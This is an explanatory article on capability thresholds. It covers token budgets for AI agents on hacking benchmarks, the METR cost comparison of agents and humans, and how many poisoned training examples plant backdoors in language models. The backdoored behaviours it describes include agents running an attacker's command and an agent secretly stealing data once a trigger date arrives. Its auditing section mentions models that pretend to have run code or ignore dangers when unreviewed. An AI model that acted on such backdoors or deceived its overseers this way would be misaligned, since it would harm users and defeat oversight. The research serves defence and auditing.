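A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if b is 1, and 1.6 times as many if b is 0.7. AISI also offers a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. This rises faster than the fitted law, under which an hour of work needs only 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a minute, so the rule of thumb is very rough.

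The power law helps explain why success rises steadily with the logarithm of the budget. If the lengths of a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget makes the same number of additional tasks feasible.

An exponent near 1 suggests that longer tasks take more compute simply because they contain more work. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from using more compute to get beyond a model's usual level, where returns diminish. It predicts that the compute a model needs will rise in proportion to task length up to a point, after which each further gain will take more compute than the last.

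Using the success that took the least compute on each task biases the estimate. It understates what a success normally takes, because it picks the luckiest run of the most efficient model. Adding runs can only lower it further, just as adding seeds lowers an any-seed threshold. If an evaluator set the compute budget at this minimum, most runs would fail. However, the estimate overstates the least compute that could possibly suffice, since nobody has tried every model, prompt and run.

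The exponent can be too high or too low. Models solve short tasks far more often than long ones, so the minimum for a short task is taken over more successes. Suppose typical compute is exactly proportional to human time, and individual successes vary around it by a factor of two (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The smallest of 100 successes at a one-minute task will use about 5.7 times less compute than a typical one, while the smaller of two successes at a ten-hour task will use only about 1.5 times less. A line through these two minimums has an exponent of 1.2 instead of 1.

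The cap has the opposite effect. If a long task typically takes 100 million tokens and every run stops at 50 million, the data include only successes that used unusually few tokens, and tasks with no success drop out. Long tasks then appear to need fewer tokens than they do, which flattens the line. Treating the unsolved tasks as censored instead of omitting them would reduce this error. A run in which the agent cheats or already has the answer can also distort the fit, because it may well be the recorded "success" that used the fewest tokens.

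### The cap changes the trend

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts them off first and shortens the measured time horizon. AISI estimated the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time on its hacking challenges, using caps of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. For one recent model, the larger cap raised this horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, it rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

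If tokens were the only constraint, multiplying the cap by 20 would multiply the longest feasible task by 20^(1/b), which is 20 times for an exponent b of 1 and about 72 times for 0.7. The actual increases were 6 and 7 times. The comparison is rough, because the power law describes the successes that used the fewest tokens and the horizon requires 80% reliability, but it suggests that these models were also limited by their ability.

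Older models gain less from a higher cap because they get stuck sooner. A low cap therefore hides some of the difference between generations and makes progress look slower. For models released over the year before the study, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper with the larger cap. The news site The Decoder reports that the horizon in the study doubled every 67 to 91 days with the small cap and every 40 to 50 days with the large one. Over a year, those rates would multiply the horizon by 16 to 44 with the small cap and by about 160 to 560 with the large one.

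The 60% figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. The longest of AISI's hacking challenges, as described in an earlier study, took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. A 14-hour horizon is beyond that range, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Most of the human times were also expert estimates rather than measurements.

Other trends have the same weakness. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found that cyber horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus estimated that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, given a budget of 2 million tokens, could succeed at three-hour tasks half the time.

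A threshold that lies below the cap is more stable. If a model needs 2 million tokens to solve half the tasks, it still needs 2 million after the evaluator raises the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million, unless knowing about the larger budget changes how it works. Raising the cap only lets the evaluator measure some thresholds that were previously censored. However, a low cap is most likely to censor the thresholds for the hardest and most dangerous tasks.

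### How large a budget is informative?

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing with more compute. A failure on a smaller budget may mean only that the run ended too soon, so a low score is better evidence of low ability when the budget is above this minimum.

A minimum informative budget is also a threshold, but success means that the curve has flattened, at whatever height. McFadyen and colleagues test for flatness using scores instead of reach. By their test, the minimum informative budget is at most 16,000 tokens on HealthBench. On TerminalBench, the curve had not flattened by 10 million tokens, the largest budget tested, so the threshold is somewhere above that. On the hacking challenges, the same was true of all ten models at 50 million tokens.

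The test counts a curve as flat if it grows by less than one point per tenfold increase, but the result is sensitive to chance when there are few tasks. FrontierMath has 12 tasks, with five runs per task in each feedback condition, so one extra success during the last doubling adds 1.7 points. This is equivalent to 5.5 points per tenfold increase, which is enough to change the result from flat to rising.

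A curve can also be flat before it rises. An evaluator who stopped at 20 million tokens and recorded only whether a model completed The Last Ones would see a flat line at zero. Counting completed steps, as AISI does, shows progress earlier.

The budget needed for an informative test also changes with each model generation. On FrontierMath, later models generally kept improving at budgets where the two oldest had stopped. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise found that the largest useful token budget had grown over time, while the gain per token showed no consistent trend. An evaluator who keeps using a budget chosen for last year's models will probably underestimate what this year's models can do.

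### When people become the better investment

A token count doesn't show whether an agent is worth using. METR (2026) addresses this with the expenditure horizon. If an agent and a person who each spend x dollars reach scores s_A(x) and s_H(x), the horizon is

E = sup { x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) },

where "sup" means, in effect, the largest such x. A higher horizon is better for the agent, whereas a lower threshold is better.

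METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. Two leading contestants estimated that six of their records, which together saved 9.8%, took about 140 hours of work. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates to match the contestants' own. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

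Six models then worked alone from record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds, with up to $10,000 each for tokens and experiments. Many of their apparent improvements were noise. Each agent kept the best of many timings that varied slightly, which favours lucky measurements, as does recording only the success that used the fewest resources. METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were about zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

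The result depends heavily on the assumed price of human progress. METR recalculated the horizons of the two strongest agents at three prices. The agent and the person have made equal progress at each horizon, so the horizon is also a point on the agent's own capability curve. Dividing the horizon by the human price gives the agent's speedup at that level of spending.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speedup there | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speedup there |
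|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Opus 4.8 gained only about another 0.1% between $3,300 and $14,400. At METR's central estimate, a person would have gained more than 4% for the same extra $11,100. The $14,400 figure is above METR's spending limit, so it appears to come from extrapolating the curve. GPT-5.5 ranks slightly ahead at the lowest human price but behind at the other two.

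Several choices in the comparison favour the humans. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, partly because the agents had 32 GPUs available the whole time. METR left out the contestants' GPU spending, which was modest. Record 78 also included work by earlier AI agents, which may have taken some of the easy improvements. However, the contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. More capable models have come out since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the newest models tested.

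The horizon exists only if people eventually overtake the agent. *When Agents Slow Down* supports that assumption for programming contests, where human contestants kept improving long after agents had slowed. In case agents come to lead at every budget, METR suggests dividing the human cost of reaching a fixed score by the agent's cost of reaching it. This ratio of two thresholds stays finite as long as both people and agents can reach the score.

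### Needing less or reaching more

McFadyen and colleagues distinguished between reach, reliability and efficiency, which shows how much of a model's progress a threshold captures. The table gives their estimates of the change from the oldest to the newest model on each benchmark, for a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Share of tasks within reach | Success rate on those tasks | Output tokens per solved task |
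|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | +49 points | +22 points | 75% fewer |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +60 points | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |
| HealthBench | +10 points | no clear change | 49% fewer |

Newer models improve mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, but they also use fewer tokens. On the hacking challenges that every model could solve, the newest model used 60% fewer tokens than the oldest. A threshold for an easy target would reflect that improvement, but almost none of the progress on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam.

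McFadyen and colleagues also calculated the smallest budget at which a model succeeds in more than 5% of runs, which is in effect a threshold with a very easy target. On the hacking challenges, newer models tended to need smaller budgets, but the relationship was loose, with a rank correlation of −0.36 (−1 would mean that every newer model needed less). The score at the largest budget rose with release date almost without exception, with a correlation of +0.94, so it tracked progress clearly better than this threshold did. A threshold with a harder target would also have reflected how well a model can do with a large budget.

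More recent results show both kinds of progress. GPT-6 Astra cost less per success than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Irregular found that it also succeeded more often, at 30% versus 15% on medium challenges and 39% versus 17% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest "Elite" challenges, so the thresholds there remain censored for both. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also getting further. AISI found that GLM-5.2, with up to 100 million tokens, got as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older.

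Newer models can do better than their predecessors on average but still do worse on some tasks. AISI found such declines on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An old model's threshold for a particular dangerous task is therefore not a safe upper limit for its successor, which may need more tokens or fail altogether.

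## How much training data makes an unwanted behaviour appear?

Data poisoning means adding examples to a model's training data to teach it to misbehave, often only when a particular word or phrase (the trigger) appears in its input. Researchers call this kind of hidden behaviour a backdoor. The threshold is the smallest number of poisoned examples that produces the behaviour at a stated rate.

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data, which makes large models look safer because they train on more text. If an attacker must poison 0.1% of the data, training on 20 times as much text means the attacker has to plant 20 times as many documents. But the extra text gives no protection if the attack takes a fixed number of documents.

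### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models to find out which is right. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using training compute efficiently, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random points in the training data, using three random seeds for each count.

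The unwanted behaviour was producing gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured it by comparing the perplexity of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger, using 300 test prompts. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens that seem equally likely at each step, so it is very high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 as success.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents. It succeeded at every size with 250 or 500, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model.

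Three seeds are weak evidence for any one combination. But if all eight combinations have the same success probability at each document count, the 24 successes at 250 documents suggest a probability above 88%, and the 24 failures at 100 documents suggest a probability below 12%.

### How constant is "near-constant"?

In the final results, every model's threshold is above 100 documents and at most 250. The threshold could still vary with model size within that range. If it is just over 100 documents for the smallest model and 250 for the largest, it grows 2.5 times while model size grows 21.7 times. The threshold would then be proportional to model size raised to the power of about 0.3, because log 2.5 / log 21.7 is about 0.3. The results are equally consistent with a decline of the same steepness.

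Even at the steepest growth, a power of 0.3, the number of documents needed rises far more slowly than a fixed share of the training data, which would grow with a power of 1. For a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested, the number would rise from 250 to about 1,000, compared with 25,000 for a fixed share.

The curves recorded during training narrow the range. Since the documents are spread evenly through the training data, models of all sizes have seen the same number of them after the same fraction of training. Souly and colleagues found that the behaviour appeared at similar stages in all the models, most closely with 500 documents, where the ranges for the different sizes overlapped. If the number needed differed by 20% between the smallest and largest models, it would scale with model size to the power of only 0.06.

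But the overlap does not establish a figure that precise, because ranges from three seeds can overlap even when there is a modest trend. A half-finished run with 500 documents is also not equivalent to a complete run with 250. The curves make growth near the 0.3 power unlikely, but slow growth, no growth and a slow decline all remain possible.

The fine-tuning experiments give a tighter limit on the effect of clean data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The threshold for 80% success was between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three sizes. A hundredfold increase in data therefore multiplied the threshold by at most 1.8, which means it grew no faster than dataset size to the power 0.13. The researchers' fitted formula implies a rise of about 17% over the same range. Most of these settings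 had only two or three runs, and some of the largest had one.

The number of poisoned examples needed barely changed with the amount of clean data, but it depended strongly on the learning rate. With 1,000 examples in total, reducing the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the threshold from 20 poisoned examples to 90.

### Larger models and harder behaviours

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studies backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of weights that people train and share to add to a model without changing the original. The adapters taught a model to flag malicious prompts, but the backdoor made it label them as harmless when the trigger was present. Lelle calls a count reliable if the success rate averages above 90% over three seeds and varies little between them.

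A 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 23 examples to show the unwanted behaviour reliably, and a 7-billion-parameter model needed at most 15. The larger model already showed it 58% of the time with 5 examples, so its threshold could be well below 15. A fall from 23 to 15 would mean that the threshold scales as model size to the power −0.28, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The smaller model's threshold is also uncertain, because its average success rate was 79% with 21 examples, 69% with 22 and 92% with 23.

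Lelle used the same 546 clean examples for both models, whereas Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean text. The two results are compatible if larger models learn from fewer poisoned examples and the extra clean text partly offsets this. In that case, the number of poisoned examples needed would stay nearly constant when training data grows in step with model size, but a larger model trained on the same data would need fewer.

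Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a similar effect of size. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned the models into agents using clean data. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command. Agents did so at least once in 32 tries on 13.1% of test prompts at the smallest size, 51.9% at the middle size and 92.7% at the largest. If success means reaching 50% of prompts, the threshold is above 0.1% of the pretraining data for the smallest model and at most 0.1% for the other two.

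That share amounts to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents that made models write gibberish. Part of the gap may come from when the researchers tested their models. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish straight after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues tested after several further stages of training, which can remove a backdoor. In the language-switching experiments, about 100 corrective examples were enough to cut the behaviour to below 30%.

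The largest agent still occasionally ran the command when only 0.0005% of its training data, or about 500,000 tokens, was poisoned. But this result came from a single training run, and occasional success is a much easier criterion to meet than 50% success.

Harder behaviours seem to need more examples in fine-tuning too. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to secretly steal data alongside its normal work once the date reached a chosen year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs, and counted a run as a success if the agent stole data on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. The language-switching backdoor had needed fewer than 100, though with a different model and an easier target.

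As in the earlier experiments, the number of examples, not their share of the training data, predicted success. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. In one setting, four random seeds gave success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their final training losses were almost identical.

Clean examples did affect whether the behaviour stayed hidden. Of the 36 successful models trained on no more poisoned examples than clean ones, 31 misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones. If success means that the agent misbehaves only after the trigger, adding poisoned examples can turn a success into a failure.

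The evidence for a near-constant count therefore covers one behaviour at a time, under one training procedure. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the original study, limits the claim to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours in that study's set-up.

General damage to a model may follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts clean text after training on partly poisoned data. In their training runs, the relative rise in perplexity was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and the exponent a varies with model size and training time.

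They then solved a simplified regression problem in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The chance of an example exceeding size u falls as u⁻ʳ. If the numbers of parameters and examples grow in a fixed ratio, the damage is proportional to ε^(r/(r+2)) for small ε, where ε is the poisoned share. If examples far outnumber parameters, the damage is proportional to ε^(2−2/r). With r = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so halving the damage requires cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 3.2 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

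This theory does not cover triggered behaviours, so it neither supports nor contradicts the 250-document result. It is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a scaling rule found at one ratio of data to model size holds at another.

### When clean data makes the behaviour appear

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also lower the threshold. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from data written by a copy of itself, even when the data seems unrelated to the trait. Clarke and colleagues told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers, with no words, for prompts containing the name Michael. The same model, without the German instruction, wrote clean lists for prompts with other names or no name. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies on these lists and asked them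 ordinary questions.

A model trained only on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training does not explain the difference, because a model trained only on the 5,000 lists for as many steps as the full mixture still never answered in German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

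Another experiment kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The German rate rose from 0% with no poisoned lists to 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, then fell to 0% when all were poisoned. A second set of runs gave a rate of 36.7% at the 30% share and peaked at a 35% share, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain. The rate rose and then fell in both sets, so a bisection search that began with 30,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones would wrongly rule out every smaller share.

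Adding clean training data can also strengthen unwanted behaviours that don't come from hidden traces in lists of numbers. After training on 600 outdated bird names, Qwen3-8B adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its responses to the trigger, and adding 20,000 current bird names raised this to 71.9%. In a small image classifier, adding clean images raised the rate of triggered errors from 9.8% to 60.5%. The effect was weaker for examples of cheating on tests, where adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned responses from 6.7% to 15.7%.

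In a second model, Gemma 3 4B, trained without clean data, the average peak rate of German answers was 26% with 50,000 poisoned lists and 52% with 75,000, so the threshold for a 50% rate lies between those two counts. With 2,500 poisoned lists mixed into 97,500 clean ones, the rate was 92%. This suggests that clean data cut the threshold by a factor of at least 20, though the 92% figure comes from one run.

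Clean data could only partly replace poisoned data. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect on Qwen3-8B, 650 gave a German rate of 33% at the end of training, and 1,500 gave 70%. The minimum number of poisoned lists also seemed to depend on the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update. With 500 poisoned lists, the behaviour never appeared at batch sizes of 64 or less and appeared in some runs at 128 and 256. It began to appear close to the batch size at which an average batch contains one poisoned list. With so few poisoned lists, adding still more clean ones made the behaviour rarer again.

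### Why the whole mixture matters

Clarke and colleagues explain the main effect with a regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the data doesn't show which of them goes with German. Training favours small changes to the model, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change because the task is a much stronger signal than a single name. Ordinary questions contain the name but not the task, so the trained model answers them in English. Clean examples contain the task without the German influence, which rules out the task as the cause and leaves the name.

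In the regression model, the share of the trait that the trained model shows after the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + wN)).

Here P is the number of poisoned examples and N is the number of clean ones. The weight w measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same prompts without the trigger). The constants a and c represent training's resistance to change, measured in examples. The task constant a is small, and the trigger constant c is large. Clarke and colleagues illustrate with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples and w = 1, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples.

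Solving the equation for P gives the threshold. For a target of L = 50%, it is

P = c / (1 − c/(a + wN)),

or infinite if a + wN is no larger than c. The same illustrative constants give these thresholds:

| Clean examples | Threshold with closely matched clean data (w = 1) | Threshold with loosely matched clean data (w = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | infinite | infinite |
| 2,000 | 5,591 | infinite |
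| 5,000 | 2,134 | infinite |
| 20,000 | 1,621 | 5,591 |
| 100,000 | 1,523 | 1,763 |

A statement such as "this behaviour takes 1,600 poisoned examples" is therefore incomplete without the amount and type of clean data. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset alone may find nothing, then mix it with harmless data of the same kind and produce the behaviour. But when the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German rate fell to 0%.

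The right-hand side of the equation may also explain how these results fit with a near-constant count. Once clean data is plentiful, the threshold stays close to c, which is 1,500 examples here, even as more clean data is added. Pretraining data contains vast amounts of ordinary text, so the models that learned to write gibberish may all have been on this flat part of the curve. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, so this is a conjecture.

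The regression model captures the general shape of the results better than the details. At a fixed total, it predicts a peak at a poisoned share of √w / (1 + √w), which is 50% for closely matched data. The observed peaks were at 30% and 35%, which would require w to be about 0.2 or 0.3, even though the clean prompts differed from the poisoned ones in little more than the name. The model also does not account for batches, and it cannot explain why Gemma eventually learned from poisoned lists alone.

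### Does a low threshold reveal a hidden behaviour?

A model that needs very little training to show a behaviour may already have had a tendency towards it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use this idea to audit models for behaviours that appear only in situations the auditor has not thought to test. They limit the share of parameters that training can change and keep the amount of data fixed.

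An auditor first collects a few hundred examples that openly show the suspected behaviour. The auditor fine-tunes the model on them several times, each time updating a different, randomly chosen share of its parameters (or of an adapter's parameters, for the larger models). Another language model scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts. The auditor then divides each score by the score from training all the parameters. A ratio near 1 means that the limited training brought out the behaviour almost as strongly as full training did.

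Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress, but only after several turns of conversation. Training 5% of the parameters brought out about as much distress as training all of them. Two control behaviours, answering in modern Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, needed at least 25%. Another model, Qwen3.6-35B, sometimes pretends to have run code. At 5% of parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. An extensive search of prompts had found neither of those last two behaviours in the model.

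A low threshold does not show that a model already tended towards a behaviour, because the behaviour may simply be easy to learn. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned one model on 30 ordinary tasks. The model reached human-level performance with only dozens of examples on some tasks but needed thousands on others. Its accuracy before fine-tuning did not reliably predict which tasks would need few examples. Distress might likewise be easier to learn than constant references to birds, even for a model with no tendency towards either.

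The poisoning experiments are a more direct warning that a model can acquire some new behaviours with very few resources. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German after a meaningless phrase from as few as 20 examples, and it almost certainly didn't do this before. The resource in that case was data rather than parameters, but the lesson applies to both.

Comparing different models on the same behaviour removes differences in difficulty between behaviours. Kane and colleagues trained two other models to express distress, and with 25% of parameters or fewer, neither came as close to its own full score as Gemma did. However, some models may learn everything faster. A stronger test is to measure whether the suspect model's advantage over a control model is larger for the suspected behaviour than for unrelated ones.

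The best evidence comes from five pairs of models that the researchers built themselves. Only one model in each pair had a hidden behaviour, such as ignoring dangers when it seemed that nobody would review its answers. Ten types of prompting attack failed to distinguish the models within each pair, but with 5% of parameters trained, the model with the hidden behaviour scored higher in every pair. The method also distinguished seven models built by other researchers from the original model they were based on, using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues had chosen those seven partly because they showed their behaviours clearly.

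The threshold is less stable than the ranking. To learn distress, Gemma needed 5% of its parameters to be trainable in the comparison with other behaviours, but 15% to 25% in the comparison with other models. The auditor also has to test the right range, because a model learns nothing when too few parameters can change, and when all parameters can change, models learn the behaviour whether or not they already had it.

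A high threshold does not rule out a hidden behaviour. Researchers had trained one of the five models to leave tasks unfinished, and it differed most from its control when 10% to 50% of parameters could change. In a test of all five models on all five behaviours, where only 5% of parameters could change, even this model was hard to train to leave tasks unfinished. An auditor who ran only that test would have missed the behaviour.

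Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour. False alarms matter most when auditors check for many behaviours and most are absent. Suppose a model has one of 100 suspected behaviours, and the method always detects a behaviour that is present but also flags 5% of those that are absent. The method would flag about six behaviours, and about five of them would be false alarms.

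## How do thresholds change with scale?

A threshold scaling curve plots the threshold against model size, task size or release date. In the two earlier examples, the number of poisoned documents needed to install a backdoor hardly changed with model size, and the minimum number of tokens needed for a task rose almost in proportion to the time the task takes a human. People usually draw such curves to estimate unmeasured thresholds for a larger task or a later year. The estimate depends on the formula they fit, and several formulas often fit a handful of points about equally well.

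### From thresholds to a curve

Each point on the curve comes from a complete search, such as a bisection with several seeds. If T is the threshold and N the size, the usual candidates are:

| Formula | What doubling N does to the threshold |
|---|---|
| Constant: T = a | nothing |
| Logarithmic: T = a ln N + b | adds 0.69a |
| Power law: T = aNᵇ | multiplies it by 2ᵇ |
| Linear: T = aN + b | roughly doubles it once N is large |

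When both axes are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line and a logarithmic curve flattens as it rises. Experimenters usually fit the logarithm of the threshold so that a 10% error counts the same at every size.

A lack-of-fit test uses the spread between seeds to judge whether a curve misses the data by more than chance would explain. Take the logarithm of every seed's threshold. With m sizes, three seeds at each, and a formula with k fitted constants, calculate

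F = [A / (m − k)] / [S / (2m)].

S is the sum of the squared differences between each seed's value and the average at its size. A is three times the sum of the squared differences between those averages and the curve. If the formula is right, F is usually near 1. The p-value is the probability that a correct formula would give an F at least as large as the one observed, and experimenters commonly reject a formula when p is below 0.05. A high p-value shows only that the formula is compatible with the data, and several formulas can be compatible with the same data.

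Censored thresholds can distort the fitted curve because they tend to occur at one end of it. Suppose the true thresholds at sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160, but the experiment stops at 100. Entering 100 for the last point lowers the fitted power-law exponent from 1 to 0.86, and the prediction for size 64 from 640 to about 400. Dropping that point recovers the true curve in this noiseless example, but when thresholds vary between seeds, dropping the censored ones removes high values and pulls the curve down.

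A sound fit treats each censored threshold as a lower bound. If log thresholds scatter around the curve f(N) with standard deviation σ, a threshold censored at c contributes the probability

1 − Φ((ln c − ln f(N)) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The experimenter then picks the curve that makes all the results, measured and censored, most probable.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a benchmark that tracked commercial optimisation software over 21 years on 1,892 problems. If a program had not found the best solution within 30,000 seconds, the benchmark recorded that limit as its solution time. Older programs presumably hit the limit more often, so the benchmark understates their solution times and therefore the progress since.

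### The smallest network that memorises N facts

The memorisation experiments of Basareh and colleagues are an unusually complete example. Each fact had the form "Paris, capital of, France", with the last item chosen at random, so a network could learn it only by memorising. They made 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, using three relations and between 15 and 16,640 entities. For each dataset, they looked for the narrowest one-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that could memorise it.

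A run succeeded if the network got every fact right for 50 training steps in a row within 40,000 steps. The search started at width 32, halved or doubled the width, and then bisected. A seed that still failed at width 256 counted as a failure.

Basareh and colleagues ran this search with three seeds for each combination of training settings. They varied the learning rate, how far and how long it fell during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. An automated procedure used earlier results to pick promising combinations, trying 60 for each of two ways of lowering the learning rate, so each point on the curve draws on 360 width searches.

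The formula that fitted best was

width = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09,

with a p-value of 0.67. The 80.6 matters only for small datasets. Beyond them, each doubling of the number of facts adds about 1.9 to the width. The best power law, 1.38 × N^0.259, makes the network 20% wider with each doubling, and the test rejects it (p = 0.00003).

| Facts | Measured width (average of three seeds) | Logarithmic formula | Power law |
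|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 13.3 |
| 12,480 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| 1 million | not measured | 28 | 49 |

The power law is too high at both ends and too low in the middle, because the data curve and a power law is a straight line on log-log axes. With only the eight datasets up to 6,240 facts, which span a factor of 139 in size, the power law passes the test (p = 0.23). Adding the dataset of 12,480 facts lowers the p-value to 0.028. Without that dataset, either formula would have been defensible, but they predict different network widths at a million facts, where the wider network would have about three times as many parameters in its attention and feed-forward layers as the narrower one.

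A million facts is still 20 times the largest dataset tested, so no test within the measured range can show that the logarithmic formula holds at that size. Basareh and colleagues also checked the formula by fixing the width and looking for the largest dataset the network could memorise. The logarithmic formula with an offset was again the only one to pass, though by a smaller margin (p = 0.085). When refitted, it predicts a width of 29 at a million facts, close to the earlier 28, while the power law's prediction rises from 49 to 66.

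The test's result also depends on how much the seeds scatter. When Basareh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer architecture, OLMo-3, on the eight smaller datasets, the test rejected neither a power law (F = 1.47, p = 0.25) nor a logarithm. Most of the scatter, 88% of S, came from the 90-fact dataset, whose three seeds gave three different widths. If all three had given their average of 3, F would have been about 14, and the test would have rejected both formulas. Widths are whole numbers, so a smooth curve will miss small ones by a noticeable percentage even if its general shape is right.

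The logarithmic law also applies only to width. The network's embedding table has a row of numbers for each token, including one for every entity, so it grows with the dataset. When the number of facts increased 32-fold, from 1,560 to 49,920, the width grew 1.8 times but the total number of parameters grew about 47 times. Measured in total parameters, the threshold therefore grows slightly faster than the number of facts.

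The width depends on the number of relations as well as the number of facts. With the number of facts fixed at 9,216, the width ranged from 6 for one relation to 46 for 64 relations.

### The curve also measures the experimenters

Basareh and colleagues then repeated the width experiment, tuning only the learning rate and batch size, which they say is as much as earlier researchers had tuned. The required width grew as a power of the number of facts, with an exponent between 0.73 and 0.77. Ten times as many facts now required a network about 5.6 times as wide, compared with 1.8 times under the power law fitted to the fully tuned results.

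Weak tuning made the curve steeper because it overestimated thresholds by a factor that roughly tripled with each tenfold increase in facts. It also hid the space networks can save when facts follow rules, such as "if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling". With full tuning, datasets with such rules needed narrower networks than random facts did from 360 facts upwards, but with weak tuning both needed the same width.

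Batching, rather than tuning, may account for part of the difference, because the fully tuned networks trained on every fact at every step, whereas the limited search also selected the batch size. In either case, the steep curve reflected a training procedure that got worse as the task grew, though readers could easily have mistaken it for a property of transformers.

The limit on training steps can distort a curve in the same way. The number of steps needed to memorise the facts rose steeply as the width approached the minimum. A lower step limit would therefore have produced higher thresholds, because networks that were wide enough but slow to learn would have counted as failures.

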